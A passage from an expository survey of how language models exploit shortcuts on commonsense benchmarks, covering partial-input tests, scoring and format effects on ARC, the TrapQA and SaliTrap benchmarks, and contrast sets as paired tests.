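Without the scene, the smallest model barely beat guessing on HellaSwag, but the largest got more than half of the answers right. So the filter stopped weak models from exploiting the endings, but stronger ones could still use cues that BERT had missed. On WinoGrande, scores without the context stayed close to 50% at every model size.

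On PIQA, the score with full input rose by 17.9 points from the smallest model to the largest, while the answers-only score rose by 13.0 points. Much of the apparent progress may therefore have come from judging the solutions by themselves. That can still require some everyday knowledge, because a solution may be silly whatever the task is, but it doesn't show that the model connected the solution to the task.

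### Right answers from half a question

Li and colleagues did not train their models on the benchmarks. Training on the visible part of each question makes a partial-input test stricter, because the model can learn whatever regularities the dataset contains. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco and colleagues (2021) trained two models this way on four tasks. One was RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT, and the other was COMET(BART), which had extra training on a database of everyday facts.

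The four tasks were the ARC Challenge set, PIQA, CommonsenseQA and ARCT. In ARCT, a model reads a reason and a claim and chooses the assumption that connects them. For example, the reason is that people choose not to use Google, and the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly. The right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. Each pair of scores in the table gives RoBERTa first and COMET second.

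| Task | Guessing | Full input | What the models saw in the partial test | Partial input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCT | 50 | 83.1 / 79.5 | claim and assumptions, no reason | 78.5 / 78.2 |
| PIQA | 50 | 79.5 / 79.4 | solutions only | 73.5 / 72.4 |
| ARC | 25 | 43.5 / 42.2 | options only | 24.5 / 34.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 73.8 / 72.7 | options only | 21.8 / 18.4 |

On ARCT and PIQA, the models lost only a few points when the researchers hid an essential part of the question. This happened on ARCT even though the researchers used a corrected version. In the original, the word "not" was a strong clue to the right assumption, and BERT's score fell to the level of guessing once other researchers balanced it out. CommonsenseQA was the most resistant to this problem, with models scoring close to guessing when they saw only the options.

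Branco and colleagues could not find the clues the models were using. They looked for individual words that gave the answers away and for test questions that had appeared in the models' training text, but neither explained the results.

They also used a program to search for small changes in wording that would make a model fail. In one ARC question, changing "ability" to "capacity" in a wrong option made RoBERTa choose it. Such changes reduced accuracy by 64% to 75% of its original value on ARC and by 27% to 31% on CommonsenseQA. Because the program searches for the most damaging changes, these figures are a better measure of how fragile the models were than of how often they would fail on ordinary rewording.

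### Answering with only the options

Later models can benefit from a benchmark's options without being trained on it. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models (Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) the options without the question, along with a few solved examples in the same form. In 11 of 12 cases across ARC, HellaSwag and the exam collection MMLU, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common letter. Llama 2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, where people had written the correct endings and a model had written the wrong ones, so a difference in style could have helped.

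The researchers tested several explanations, including memorisation. If the models had memorised the correct letter for each question, they should have been able to give it even when all four options were blank or identical. They hardly ever beat the simple baseline under these conditions, so memorised letters are an unlikely explanation. However, the models could still have memorised the text of the answers and used it when the real options were present.

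Next, the researchers asked the models to judge each option by itself. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they were shown all the options together. They were therefore probably comparing options, for example by detecting that three belonged to the same category and one did not.

Models that choose the right option without seeing the question might also have inferred the question from the options. To test this, the researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. In a sample of ARC questions, Llama 2 wrote an answerable question and chose the right option 43 times. In 42% of these cases, its question had the same meaning as the original. A good score without the question can therefore come from a form of reasoning, though the reconstructed questions could not account for all the correct answers.

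Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models that could write out their reasoning before answering. All of them did well above chance with only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. If it identified the right option in a share $k$ of the questions and guessed evenly among four options in the rest, then

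$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.557,$$

which gives $k \approx 0.41$. So the options alone would have given away about two fifths of the answers.

Reasoning helped more when the models could see the question. It raised accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw the options alone. With the options alone, making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer improved its score only slightly.

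The researchers then read 180 of the written explanations for ARC, from three models. Some used shallow clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the missing question. One model eliminated a food chain because spiders eat insects, not grass. When an explanation included a guess at the question, the guess matched the original in 83% of cases where the answer was right and 9% where it was wrong.

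These explanations are only indirect evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. The prompt also invited the models to use "any strategy necessary". The test therefore measures what models can do without seeing the question, and they may not use the same methods when they can see it.

One question shows a shortcut clearly. It asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine and explained that it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle. This result is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the model's explanation because the researchers changed the supposed clue directly.

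None of these tests would reveal the association in the nesting question, because the word that leads the model to choose ice is in the part they hide. Given only "sea ice" and "sandy beaches", the model would have no reason to prefer either, and the item would look sound. A low score without the question therefore shows that the options don't reveal the answer, but the question may still contain a misleading cue. Finding that cue requires changing the question itself, as in a paired test.

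### Errors that come from scoring

A wrong answer can also result from how an evaluator compares the options. In surface form competition, different wordings of the same idea split its probability. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a CommonsenseQA question that asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible option is "whirlpool bath", and the distractors include "puddle". A model may give a high probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and almost none to the rare phrase "whirlpool bath". If "puddle" then scores higher than "whirlpool bath", the model appears to have associated water with puddles and ignored the need to submerge.

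*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* gives a formula for the amount of competition. For each option $\ell$, let $G_\ell$ be the group of all strings with the same or a similar meaning. The amount of competition on question $x$ is

$$\sum_{\ell} \left( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \right).$$

Suppose a model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.50, "whirlpool bath" 0.01 and "puddle" 0.02, and that no other strings matter. The competition is then 0.50, all of it probability that "whirlpool bath" loses to "bathtub". When the exact strings are compared, "puddle" beats "whirlpool bath" by 0.02 to 0.01. If "bathtub" and "whirlpool bath" were grouped by meaning, they would beat "puddle" by 0.51 to 0.02.

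To test the idea, Holtzman and colleagues used COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. One item asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 a.m. They reversed the calculation by measuring how probable the statement "the bar closed" was after each answer. The model scored the same words each time, so different wordings of the answers could no longer compete. All the scoring methods then performed well, which is good evidence that wording had caused some of the earlier errors.

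Corrections work better on some benchmarks than on others. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model under three scoring rules. The last column gives its accuracy when it scored the options without the question.

| Benchmark | Raw probability | Corrected for length | Divided by probability without the question | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 | 36.2 |
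| ARC Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 22.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 | 10.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 | 16.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 | 43.5 |

OpenBookQA has four options, so 10.6% is far below the 25% expected from guessing. The most probable phrase was usually a distractor, which put the right answer at a disadvantage before the model was given the question. Dividing by each option's initial probability removed much of this disadvantage. However, the same correction lowered accuracy on ARC Easy by about 10 percentage points, and on HellaSwag it did much worse than correcting for length. An error that depends on the scoring rule is therefore poor evidence of a spurious association.

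### Options apart or together

Scoring affects ARC results even more when evaluators change whether the model can see all the options. Borchmann (2025), in *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging*, compared cloze scoring, which presents each option separately, with lettered scoring, which shows them together.

| Model | Challenge, apart | Challenge, together | Easy, apart | Easy, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
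| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 82 | 80 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 93 | 84 | 98 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63 | 95 | 83 | 99 |
| Mistral Large | 67 | 95 | 86 | 98 |

When shown all the options together, the largest models did almost as well on the Challenge set as on the Easy set. Borchmann concludes that for modern models, most of the apparent difference in difficulty came from the format. Some questions make little sense without the other options. For example, whether "puppy" is the correct answer to "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" depends on whether it is being compared with a chicken or a horse.

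He estimates that 31% of Challenge questions and 21% of Easy questions depend on a comparison in this way. The true shares are probably lower, because GPT-4o sorted the questions using instructions that appear to define this dependence too broadly. Under them, a question about the best tool for seeing the cells in an oak leaf counted as unanswerable without options, though most people would say "a microscope".

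Even if the 31% figure is correct, being able to compare the options is unlikely to explain Llama 3.1 70B's whole improvement, from 64% to 93%. Nearly all of that 31% of questions would have had to change from wrong to right, but the model must already have got some of them right. Fairer treatment of rare or long wordings probably explains another part. Cues in the options may also help, since newer models can often find the right answer on ARC without seeing the question. Borchmann acknowledges that showing the options may make patterns easier to exploit but thinks the advantages outweigh this. His results don't show how much each possible cause contributed.

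The format has also distorted comparisons between generations of models. Meta reported an ARC Challenge score of 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, an improvement of 35.5 points. Borchmann reran the test in both formats and inferred that Meta had scored the options separately for Llama 2 and together for Llama 3. In his measurements, the improvement was 6.8 points with the options scored separately and 11.7 points with them scored together. Most of the reported gain therefore came from the change in format.

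Forecasts based on one question format can also fail when the format changes. Li and colleagues estimated from the trend in their results that a model would need more than 100 trillion parameters to match people on PIQA, Social IQa or WinoGrande. They scored each answer separately. Borchmann showed the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 all the options at once and measured 81% on Social IQa, about 5 points below people. Better training must account for some of the difference from the forecast, but the same model scored only 63% when each answer was scored separately.

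### What the last few errors can show

Researchers still use these benchmarks in 2026. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes ARC Challenge, with separate versions for direct answers and for written reasoning. But the benchmarks have little room left to distinguish strong models. Open models released in 2024 already reached 95% on ARC Challenge and 99% on ARC Easy, and Qwen 2.5 scored 96% on OpenBookQA, compared with 92% for people. CommonsenseQA still separates weaker models. Even with lettered options, the models that Lee and colleagues tested in 2026 averaged about 20 points below the 88.9% that people scored in the original study.

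Models that score 95% on ARC Challenge cannot be answering most questions by choosing the option whose words most often appear near the words of the question, because the PMI solver did that in 2018 and scored 2%. They may still use more complex associations, such as those of a whole phrase, and may have seen some of the questions in training.

A model with 95% accuracy on the 1,172 Challenge test questions still gets about 59 wrong. These errors could come from missing facts, misleading associations or faulty questions. One could look for associations by checking how often the model picks the same wrong option as the PMI solver. With three wrong options per question, the two would match by chance about a third of the time, or in about 20 of the 59 cases. Allowing for random variation, 27 or more matches would suggest that association played a part.

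Test writers choose distractors that will tempt pupils who half know the subject, and these are often closely associated with the topic. A model that lacked the deciding fact could reasonably guess "hardness" for the mineral question. An answer that matched the PMI solver's would show which option the model favored, but not whether it had learned that people can see luster.

Faulty questions are a particular problem on CommonsenseQA. Two people checked each question, and it stayed in the dataset if at least one of them chose the expected answer, so some of the remaining questions may have more than one reasonable answer. People also disagreed with the answer key about 11% of the time. Once a model's error rate approaches that level, someone has to read each answer marked wrong to find out whether it is a mistake.

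## Models that know the fact and still choose the associated answer

A known-fact error is a wrong answer from a model that gives the relevant facts correctly when asked for them separately. For example, a model makes this error if it correctly identifies where African penguins breed but still chooses sea ice in the nesting question.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrapQA, a benchmark that measures how often models know a fact and still choose the associated answer. In one part, models have to tell scientists apart, and in the other they choose between everyday actions. The researchers switched off web search and other tools.

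### Telling two scientists apart

For the first part, Scientist QA, the researchers selected 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages. They listed each person's field, awards, education and other attributes, removed the names, and used a program to find the most similar pairs. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a short biography meant to fit both people, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained.

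One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the answer is Witten, because Einstein received the prize. Two yes-or-no questions, called probes, then ask whether Einstein received it and whether Witten did. The researchers asked each probe in its own conversation, so the answers to the probes could not help with the main question.

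The test covered four models, each with two amounts of reasoning before the answer. When the prompt gave only the two names and the description, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. When it also contained both people's profiles, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning amount produced no errors, and the highest rate was 3.38%. So the models could compare two people when the prompt supplied the facts, and nearly all the errors came when they had to recall the facts themselves.

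The table shows results for the version with names only. All figures are percentages except the counts of known-fact errors.

| Model | Reasoning | Error rate | Error rate when both probes were right | Known-fact errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.90 | 18.99 | 424 of 699 | 60.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.22 | 2.62 | 66 of 182 | 36.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.23 | 34.46 | 600 of 1,089 | 55.10 |
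| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.56 | 6.04 | 140 of 309 | 45.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.50 | 2.01 | 57 of 73 | 78.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.15 | 2.59 | 74 of 92 | 80.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.76 | 7.91 | 198 of 344 | 57.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.26 | 6.25 | 159 of 300 | 53.00 |

Gemini has the highest share of known-fact errors, but it answered both probes correctly for more than 97% of the questions, so ignorance could cause very few of its errors. The error rate when both probes were right is a better measure of how much trouble a model has using what it knows, and Gemini's was the lowest or close to it. Gemini also wrote the questions, which may have given it an advantage, and Hu and colleagues warn against ranking it with the other models.

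Models got both probes wrong in at most 5.50% of their errors. In the remaining errors, the model answered one probe correctly and missed the other, and the missed probe was more often the one about the wrong candidate. A model that lacks the fact about Einstein's prize, for instance, has no basis for ruling him out. The difference was less than 8 percentage points in five of the eight combinations, and the largest differences, for Gemini, come from fewer than 100 questions each.

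More reasoning helped some models much more than others. It cut known-fact errors from 424 to 66 in Claude and from 600 to 140 in DeepSeek, but only from 198 to 159 in GPT-5.2, and Gemini got slightly worse. Part of Claude's gain came from better recall, since it answered both probes correctly for 76.34% of the questions with low reasoning and 86.26% with high. But its error rate also fell sharply on questions where it got both probes right, so it was using the facts better.

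### What two correct probes can show

A correct answer to a yes-or-no question can be a lucky guess. Suppose that a model flips a coin whenever it doesn't know one of the two facts. It will then get both probes right in half of the cases where it knows one fact and in a quarter of those where it knows neither. If $n_2$, $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of errors with two, one and no correct probes, removing the lucky cases leaves

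$$n_2 - n_1 + n_0$$

errors in which the model really knew both facts. For Claude with low reasoning, this is $424 - 266 + 9 = 167$, or 24% of its errors instead of 61%. For Gemini with low reasoning, it is $57 - 16 + 0 = 41$, or 56% instead of 78%.

This correction is too severe for at least one model. For Claude with high reasoning, it gives $66 - 107 + 9 = -32$, which is impossible. Some wrong probe answers must come from false beliefs, which aren't matched by lucky correct answers the way wrong guesses are. A model that holds a false belief about a candidate will also often get the main question wrong. The true number of known-fact errors for each model therefore probably lies between the corrected and published numbers. Asking each probe several times in different words would narrow the range.

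Mistakes in the answer key affect the known-fact errors less than the overall error rates. If the key wrongly listed someone as never having won a prize, a model that knew about the prize would also give an answer that didn't match the key on the probe, so its error would not count as a known-fact error. Supplying the profiles would hide the mistake, because they would contain it too.

However, the probes test only the deciding fact, and the description contains several others. One sample question on the project page of Hu and colleagues describes a physicist who received the Great Immigrants Award and an honorary doctorate from the Complutense University of Madrid but never the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The answer is Einstein, and the wrong option is Ahmed Zewail, who won that prize. A model could know both facts about the Nobel Prize but not know that Einstein received the other two honours,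 which would give it some reason to doubt that the description fits him.

The main question is also harder than the probes. To answer it, a model has to recall a fact about each person, apply the word "never" and compare the results. Zhang, Li and Wu's fine-tuned models often failed to combine two facts they could state separately. The prompt on the project page asks for the answer without reasoning, so models that do little reasoning of their own had to do most of this in one step. A known-fact error may therefore come from a failure to combine facts rather than from an association favouring the wrong person. The improvement with more reasoning is consistent with either explanation.

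Most of the published facts that decide the answer are negative, and models often handle negation badly. Models made almost no errors on the version with profiles, which uses the same negative facts, so the word "never" can't explain all the errors. But with the profiles in the prompt, the model only has to check whether a prize appears in a list.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about using separate questions to test whether a model knows a fact. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) pairs such questions with the decisions models make as they work through a task step by step. It warns that even when a model answers every question correctly, this does not show that a wrong action comes purely from how the model decides. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) finds that reasonable tests of recognition give different results about which facts a model has available. Whether an error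 counts as a known-fact error therefore always depends on how the model was asked about the fact.

Evidence from inside a network can help show whether a model knows a fact, because it doesn't depend on asking a second question. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model answered wrongly in a task with competing variables. A simple classifier trained on the vectors from the model's last layer could still identify the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The information was therefore present when the model answered wrongly, though a classifier may extract information that the rest of the network can't use.

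### The key-task model

Hu and colleagues explain errors on known facts with a latent key-task model. A key is a feature of the prompt that suggests what the question is about, and a task is the relation that the language model then retrieves. The language model gives each pair of key and task a probability and combines the answers that the pairs lead to.

The main example describes a theoretical physicist with a Nobel Prize and several medals who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The options are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The correct path uses "did not formulate" to rule out Einstein, which leaves Fermi. The shortcut path goes from "special relativity" to Einstein, who formulated it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 Instant both chose Einstein.

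Let $z$ be the prompt, $y$ an answer, $k$ a key and $t$ a task. The subscript $s$ marks the shortcut and the star marks the correct path. If $\pi(k,t)$ is the share of the training text in which a key appears with a task, the theory predicts that

$$\frac{P(y_s \mid z)}{P(y^* \mid z)} \gtrsim \frac{\pi(k_s, t_s)}{\pi(k^*, t^*)} \times \frac{P(y_s \mid z; k_s, t_s)}{P(y^* \mid z; k^*, t^*)}.$$

The first fraction on the right compares how common the two paths are in training. The second compares how strongly each path favours its own answer.

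In an invented example, 900 of every million passages link special relativity with the person who formulated it, and 100 link it with someone who did not. The first fraction is then 900/100, or 9. If each path gives its own answer a probability of 0.9, the second fraction is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so Einstein is nine times as probable as Fermi. If no other answers are possible, Einstein has a probability of 90% and Fermi has 10%.

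The formula allows for two kinds of error. A model may start from the wrong key, which the researchers expect in everyday choices, or start from the right key but retrieve a more common relation, which they expect with the scientists. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) similarly attributes errors to more frequent but non-factual associations that outweigh factual ones.

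### Whether the theory explains the errors

The formula assumes that once the prompt has named two candidates, the rest of its wording does not change the balance between them. The model would then have the same preference whether the description said that the scientist formulated special relativity or that he did not. Given this assumption, the result follows almost immediately, because the shortcut is by definition the more frequent path and nothing in the prompt can offset its advantage. But much of what needs explaining is why the deciding fact does not offset it.

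The assumption can't hold for most questions either. A model that followed training frequencies alone would be right only when they favoured the right person, but Gemini answered more than 96% of the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested negation on other models and found that adding "not" nearly always moved the scores in the right direction, but often not far enough.

Hu and colleagues reply that the assumption applies only when the two candidates rarely appear together in the training text and the model has not learned how to choose between them. A model that has learned this can use the prompt and may avoid the error. They add that they chose the assumption to keep the mathematics manageable and don't claim that context generally has no effect.

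The first reply doesn't fit the benchmark very well, because the benchmark pairs the most similar scientists in the collection, and many of them probably do appear together in text. One question pairs Stephen Hawking with Paul Dirac, who held the same professorship at Cambridge.

The researchers also prove a version of the result that gives the prompt some influence. If the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each path by at most a factor $B$, then

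$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut} \mid z)}{P(\text{correct} \mid z)} \geq \frac{1}{B^2} \times \frac{\pi(\text{shortcut})}{\pi(\text{correct})}.$$

With the invented ratio of 9 to 1 and $B = 2$, the shortcut path is still at least 2.25 times as probable as the correct one. With $B = 3$, that guaranteed minimum falls to 1, and with any larger $B$ the correct path can be more probable. This account is more believable and fits the earlier evidence that models add up support for competing answers. But nobody has measured $B$, so the formula can't predict which questions a model will get wrong.

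The researchers also did not measure the training frequencies, and they couldn't have for Claude, Gemini or GPT, whose training text is not public. They accept that they have not identified frequency as the only cause of the errors, and they call their evidence behavioural. In July 2026, the abstract of *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* still said that the results "show" that hallucination can arise from biased inference. The later wording, that they "provide behavioral evidence" that some hallucinations do, is closer to what the tests support.

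They did test whether models prefer famous people. They scored each scientist's fame from the length, page views and external links of the person's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.30% of the questions. If models favored frequent names, they should have made more errors on these questions, but they made fewer in all eight combinations. Claude's error rate with low reasoning was 17.40% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34.19% otherwise. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the rates were 8.20% and 13.52%.

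The fame result is awkward for the theory as the researchers first state it. Their formal version treats the two candidates as the keys, and the names of more famous scientists should generally appear more often in text. They reply that the shortcut is a more specific association, between a person and a particular institution, award, role or field. That is reasonable, since Fermi is also famous but has a much weaker connection with special relativity. However, they did not measure these specific associations either, so their reply explains why the fame result need not refute the theory but adds no evidence for it.

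Fame could also both increase and reduce errors. Training data contains more text about famous scientists, which strengthens a model's associations with them but also provides the facts needed to rule them out. The published comparison covers all errors, including those caused by missing facts. Limiting it to questions where the model got both probes right would come closer to isolating the effect of the association.

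Some questions are much harder than others for every model. At least one of the eight combinations failed on 1,489 questions, and all eight failed on the same 10, far more than we would expect if their errors were independent. Hu and colleagues see these 10 as signs of a shared shortcut, but shared gaps in knowledge or faulty questions could also explain them.

The researchers also wrote 1,500 questions, 500 each about athletes, musicians and buildings. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 92.8% of the athlete questions, 90.4% of the musician questions and 82.6% of the building questions. In each group, it got both probes right for 425 questions and at least one wrong for the other 75. It failed 87 building questions, so at least 12 of those failures were known-fact errors. It failed only 36 athlete questions and 48 musician questions, so those totals don't guarantee any known-fact errors.

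### Choosing between everyday actions

The second part of TrapQA, Real-Life Constrained QA, has 500 questions in which the prompt gives the situation and the model chooses between two actions. Hu and colleagues took pairs of associated words from the Small World of Words project and sorted them into eight types of situation, such as tasks that need a vehicle or a particular tool. GPT wrote the questions, Claude proofread them, and the researchers removed weak ones by hand.

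In one question, a tester is waiting at an inspection pad to check a trailer's brake battery. The model has to choose between towing the trailer there and walking. The test is impossible without the trailer, but at least one model chose to walk.

The error rates on these questions were 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8.8% for GPT-5.2 and 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one of the four models failed on 211 questions, including 59.0% of those about testing how a machine works and 12.1% of those about labels attached to containers. The researchers did not design these groups for comparison.

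Some of the published questions have debatable answers. In one, a person documenting a toll error has to give a receipt to payroll, which scans receipts. The toll agency requires the original for a refund, so the expected answer is to give payroll a copy. But nothing in the question indicates that payroll keeps what it scans, so the person could hand over the original and take it back. A similar question about a washing machine doesn't have this problem because it specifies that the office shreds the sheets after scanning them.

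Two questions are about how to tell a theatre operator, during a live show, where to find a spare cable. The expected answer is to send a chat message instead of walking up and speaking. A message could also distract an operator who is running cues. Unless the cable is needed at once, it may be best to wait until the show ends, but that isn't one of the answer choices.

The questions about trailers, tractors and vehicle inspections are much clearer, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the errors. But Hu and colleagues don't report testing people on the questions, so it is hard to say how many of the 500 are debatable, or whether a model's 3.6% error rate is better or worse than human performance.

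The evidence for an association is also weaker here than with the scientists. It isn't obvious which word in the trailer question would lead a model to choose walking, since the question doesn't mention a short distance. The researchers break down the errors by subject and type of constraint, but not by the strength of the human word association behind each question. Finding more errors where the association is stronger would support their explanation. These questions also have no separate probes to test whether a model knows the relevant fact, so the errors it makes despite knowing the fact can't be separated from the rest.

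### Tasks that cannot succeed

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that look like ordinary planning problems but contain an impossible step. (The title refers to a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away.) In these requests, the cue is the numbers and details that normally call for a calculation, and the deciding fact is that the plan can't work.

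In one example, a user asks how many trips a worker needs to move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel, at no more than 8 kilograms per load, and what the trips will cost. The sand would run out through the bottom of the funnel. In another, a student plans to study the day after tomorrow to raise the score on an exam that has already been marked. In a third, a shopper wants to pay a supermarket with game tokens.

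A model passes only if it identifies the problem and does not carry out the task. The table shows the percentages for six of the 12 models.

| Model | Noticed and declined | Noticed early but complied | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 32.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 | 28.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9 | 42.4 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4 | 33.2 | 51.8 |
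| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 | 59.0 |

Wu and colleagues define the last group as answers that never mention the problem. But for nearly every model, the three columns add up to almost 100%, so the group apparently also includes answers that mention the problem late.

Their best-known claim about GLM-5.1 needs correcting too. They report that it complied 86.2% of the time even after recognising the problem, but that figure leaves out every case in which it recognised the problem and declined. Among all the answers that noticed the problem early, the share that complied is

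$$\frac{44.0}{44.0 + 27.1} \approx 62\%.$$

The same calculation gives about 20% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Answering a question after noticing its flaw can be reasonable. For example, a model might explain that a funnel won't hold sand, then calculate that using a bucket of the same capacity would take 38 trips and cost 304 yuan. Many users would find that helpful, but it could well count as a failure under the grading instructions.

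These figures do not show how common such errors are in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that models failed. They tested each candidate question on one of four strong models. A question could enter the benchmark if the model failed it and it sounded natural. If the model noticed the problem, another model rewrote the question to hide it better. The researchers state that they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate their frequency.

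The selection also affects comparisons between models. The four models used for selection, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, are among the 12 in the results, so they faced questions chosen partly because those models had failed them. But Claude Opus 4.7 also helped write and judge the candidate questions, which may have favoured it.

Some of the questions are also far from everyday life. In one, an expedition needs a compass in a magnetic field that extends for 2 kilometres and has a strength of 15,000 gauss, about the same as inside a hospital MRI scanner. Wu and colleagues report no human scores, so it is unclear how many people would notice the problem among the prices and distances.

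The models noticed fewer problems in questions with more numbers. The researchers describe this with a formula in which the probability of avoiding the trap is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mu - \lambda_1 - \cdots - \lambda_m)}},$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the evidence that the task is impossible and each $\lambda$ is the pull of one number. If the chance of noticing were 50% and each added number had a pull of 0.1, six more numbers would reduce it to about 35%. But the formula assumes that numbers never help, so it would produce a decline whatever the reason for the real one. Questions with more numbers may also be longer or more complicated, and adding numbers to otherwise identical questions would be a better test.

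### Asking for the same knowledge without the task

Wu and colleagues then checked whether models that had failed knew the deciding fact. They tried three new prompts on Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1. One added a hint that the task might be impossible, another revealed that it was a trap, and the third removed the task and asked only whether the central idea was physically possible.

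When the task was removed, the models gave a correct explanation in 90.1% to 96.5% of cases. Revealing the trap worked about as well. The hint corrected 98.8% of GLM-5.1's failures but only 60.1% of Claude's. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary common sense and that the wording of the task keeps them from using it.

That conclusion is too broad, because the experiment covered only answers in which the model had already noticed the problem and complied anyway. A model that has just pointed out that a funnel can't hold sand will naturally say so again when asked directly. The experiment shows that these models can state the fact outside the task, but it doesn't explain why other answers never mentioned it. Those answers most resemble penguin errors, and the model may have lacked the fact or failed to retrieve it. Asking about the fact on its own after every failure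 would help distinguish these two causes.

The bare questions also need a comparison set of tasks that can succeed. Every central idea in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that answered "impossible" every time would score 100% without knowing anything about funnels or compasses.

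## Testing for a shortcut by changing one fact in the question

A paired test asks each question in two versions that differ in one fact, so that the correct answer changes while the cue stays the same. A model can't pass such a test by giving the same answer every time, as it could on SaliTrap.

To turn the nesting question into a pair, a tester can change the species and keep the word "penguins":

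- African penguins nest on (A) sea ice or (B) sandy beaches.
- Emperor penguins nest on (A) sea ice or (B) sandy beaches.

A model passes the pair if it picks beaches for African penguins and ice for emperor penguins. A model that relies on the word "penguins" alone picks ice both times and fails. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Over many such pairs, however, a model that guesses would pass about a quarter, while this model would pass none.

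### Contrast sets

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, such as "pat" and "bat", to show that a single change of sound can change the meaning of a word. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extended the idea from pairs to small groups of test questions. They start with a question $x$ from an existing test and write variants that stay close to it but usually have a different correct answer. The contrast set is a sample

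$$C(x) \subseteq \{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\},$$

where $y'$ is the correct answer to the variant $x'$, $d$ is the distance between two questions, and $\varepsilon$ is a small limit. In practice, nobody computes $d$, and people who know the task well judge whether a change is small enough. A model is consistent on a contrast set if it answers the original question and every variant correctly.

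Editing an existing question changes the correct answer but keeps any accidental cues. In one dataset of sentence pairs, for example, the word "cat" almost never appeared when the second sentence followed from the first. More questions written the same way would probably have the same pattern.

The researchers wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, usually spending one to three minutes on each variant. The table shows four datasets with one variant per question. The last column is the product of the first two scores, which is the share of pairs a model would get right if its errors on the two versions were unrelated. All figures are percentages.

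| Task | Original questions | Variants | Both right | Both right if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| Judging whether a statement supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 77.4 |
| Applying a text to a new situation (ROPES) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| Analysing sentence structure (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 29.8 |

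Only the last row looks like a fixed preference. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks, but if the ending is changed to "with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The program tended to attach "with" to the same word in both versions, so it often got exactly one of them right. This problem had not shown up on a standard test of sentence structure, where the program scored 95.7%.

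The researchers also tested each other on four of the datasets to check whether the variants were harder. Their scores fell only slightly on film reviews, from 94.3% to 93.9%. On Quoref, which asks who or what a passage refers to, their scores fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so harder or less clear questions probably explain part of the model's 15-point drop there.

### What a failed pair proves

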